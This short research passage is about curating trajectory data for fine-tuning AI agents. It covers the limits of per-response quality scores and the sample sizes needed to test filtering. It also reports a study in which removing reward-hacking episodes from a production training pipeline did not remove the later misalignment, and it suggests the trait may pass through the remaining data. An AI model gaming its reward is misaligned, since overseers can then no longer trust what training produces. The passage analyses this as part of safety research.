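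Scores designed for single responses don't transfer easily to records of text and actions. *A Systematic Evaluation of Trajectory Data Curation for LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that each action depends on the observations before it, and that treating a record as one long response confuses the quality of individual actions with the coherence of the whole. Its tests of quality filtering used 200 records per test set, but detecting a 0.7% effect would have taken about 2,800.

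Filtering out bad records by their content may not be enough. Askin and colleagues cite a study of reward hacking in a production training pipeline, where filtering out the reward-hacking episodes did not remove the misalignment that followed. If the remaining episodes carry the trait the way number sequences do, an uncertainty score would have even less to detect in them than in the removed ones.
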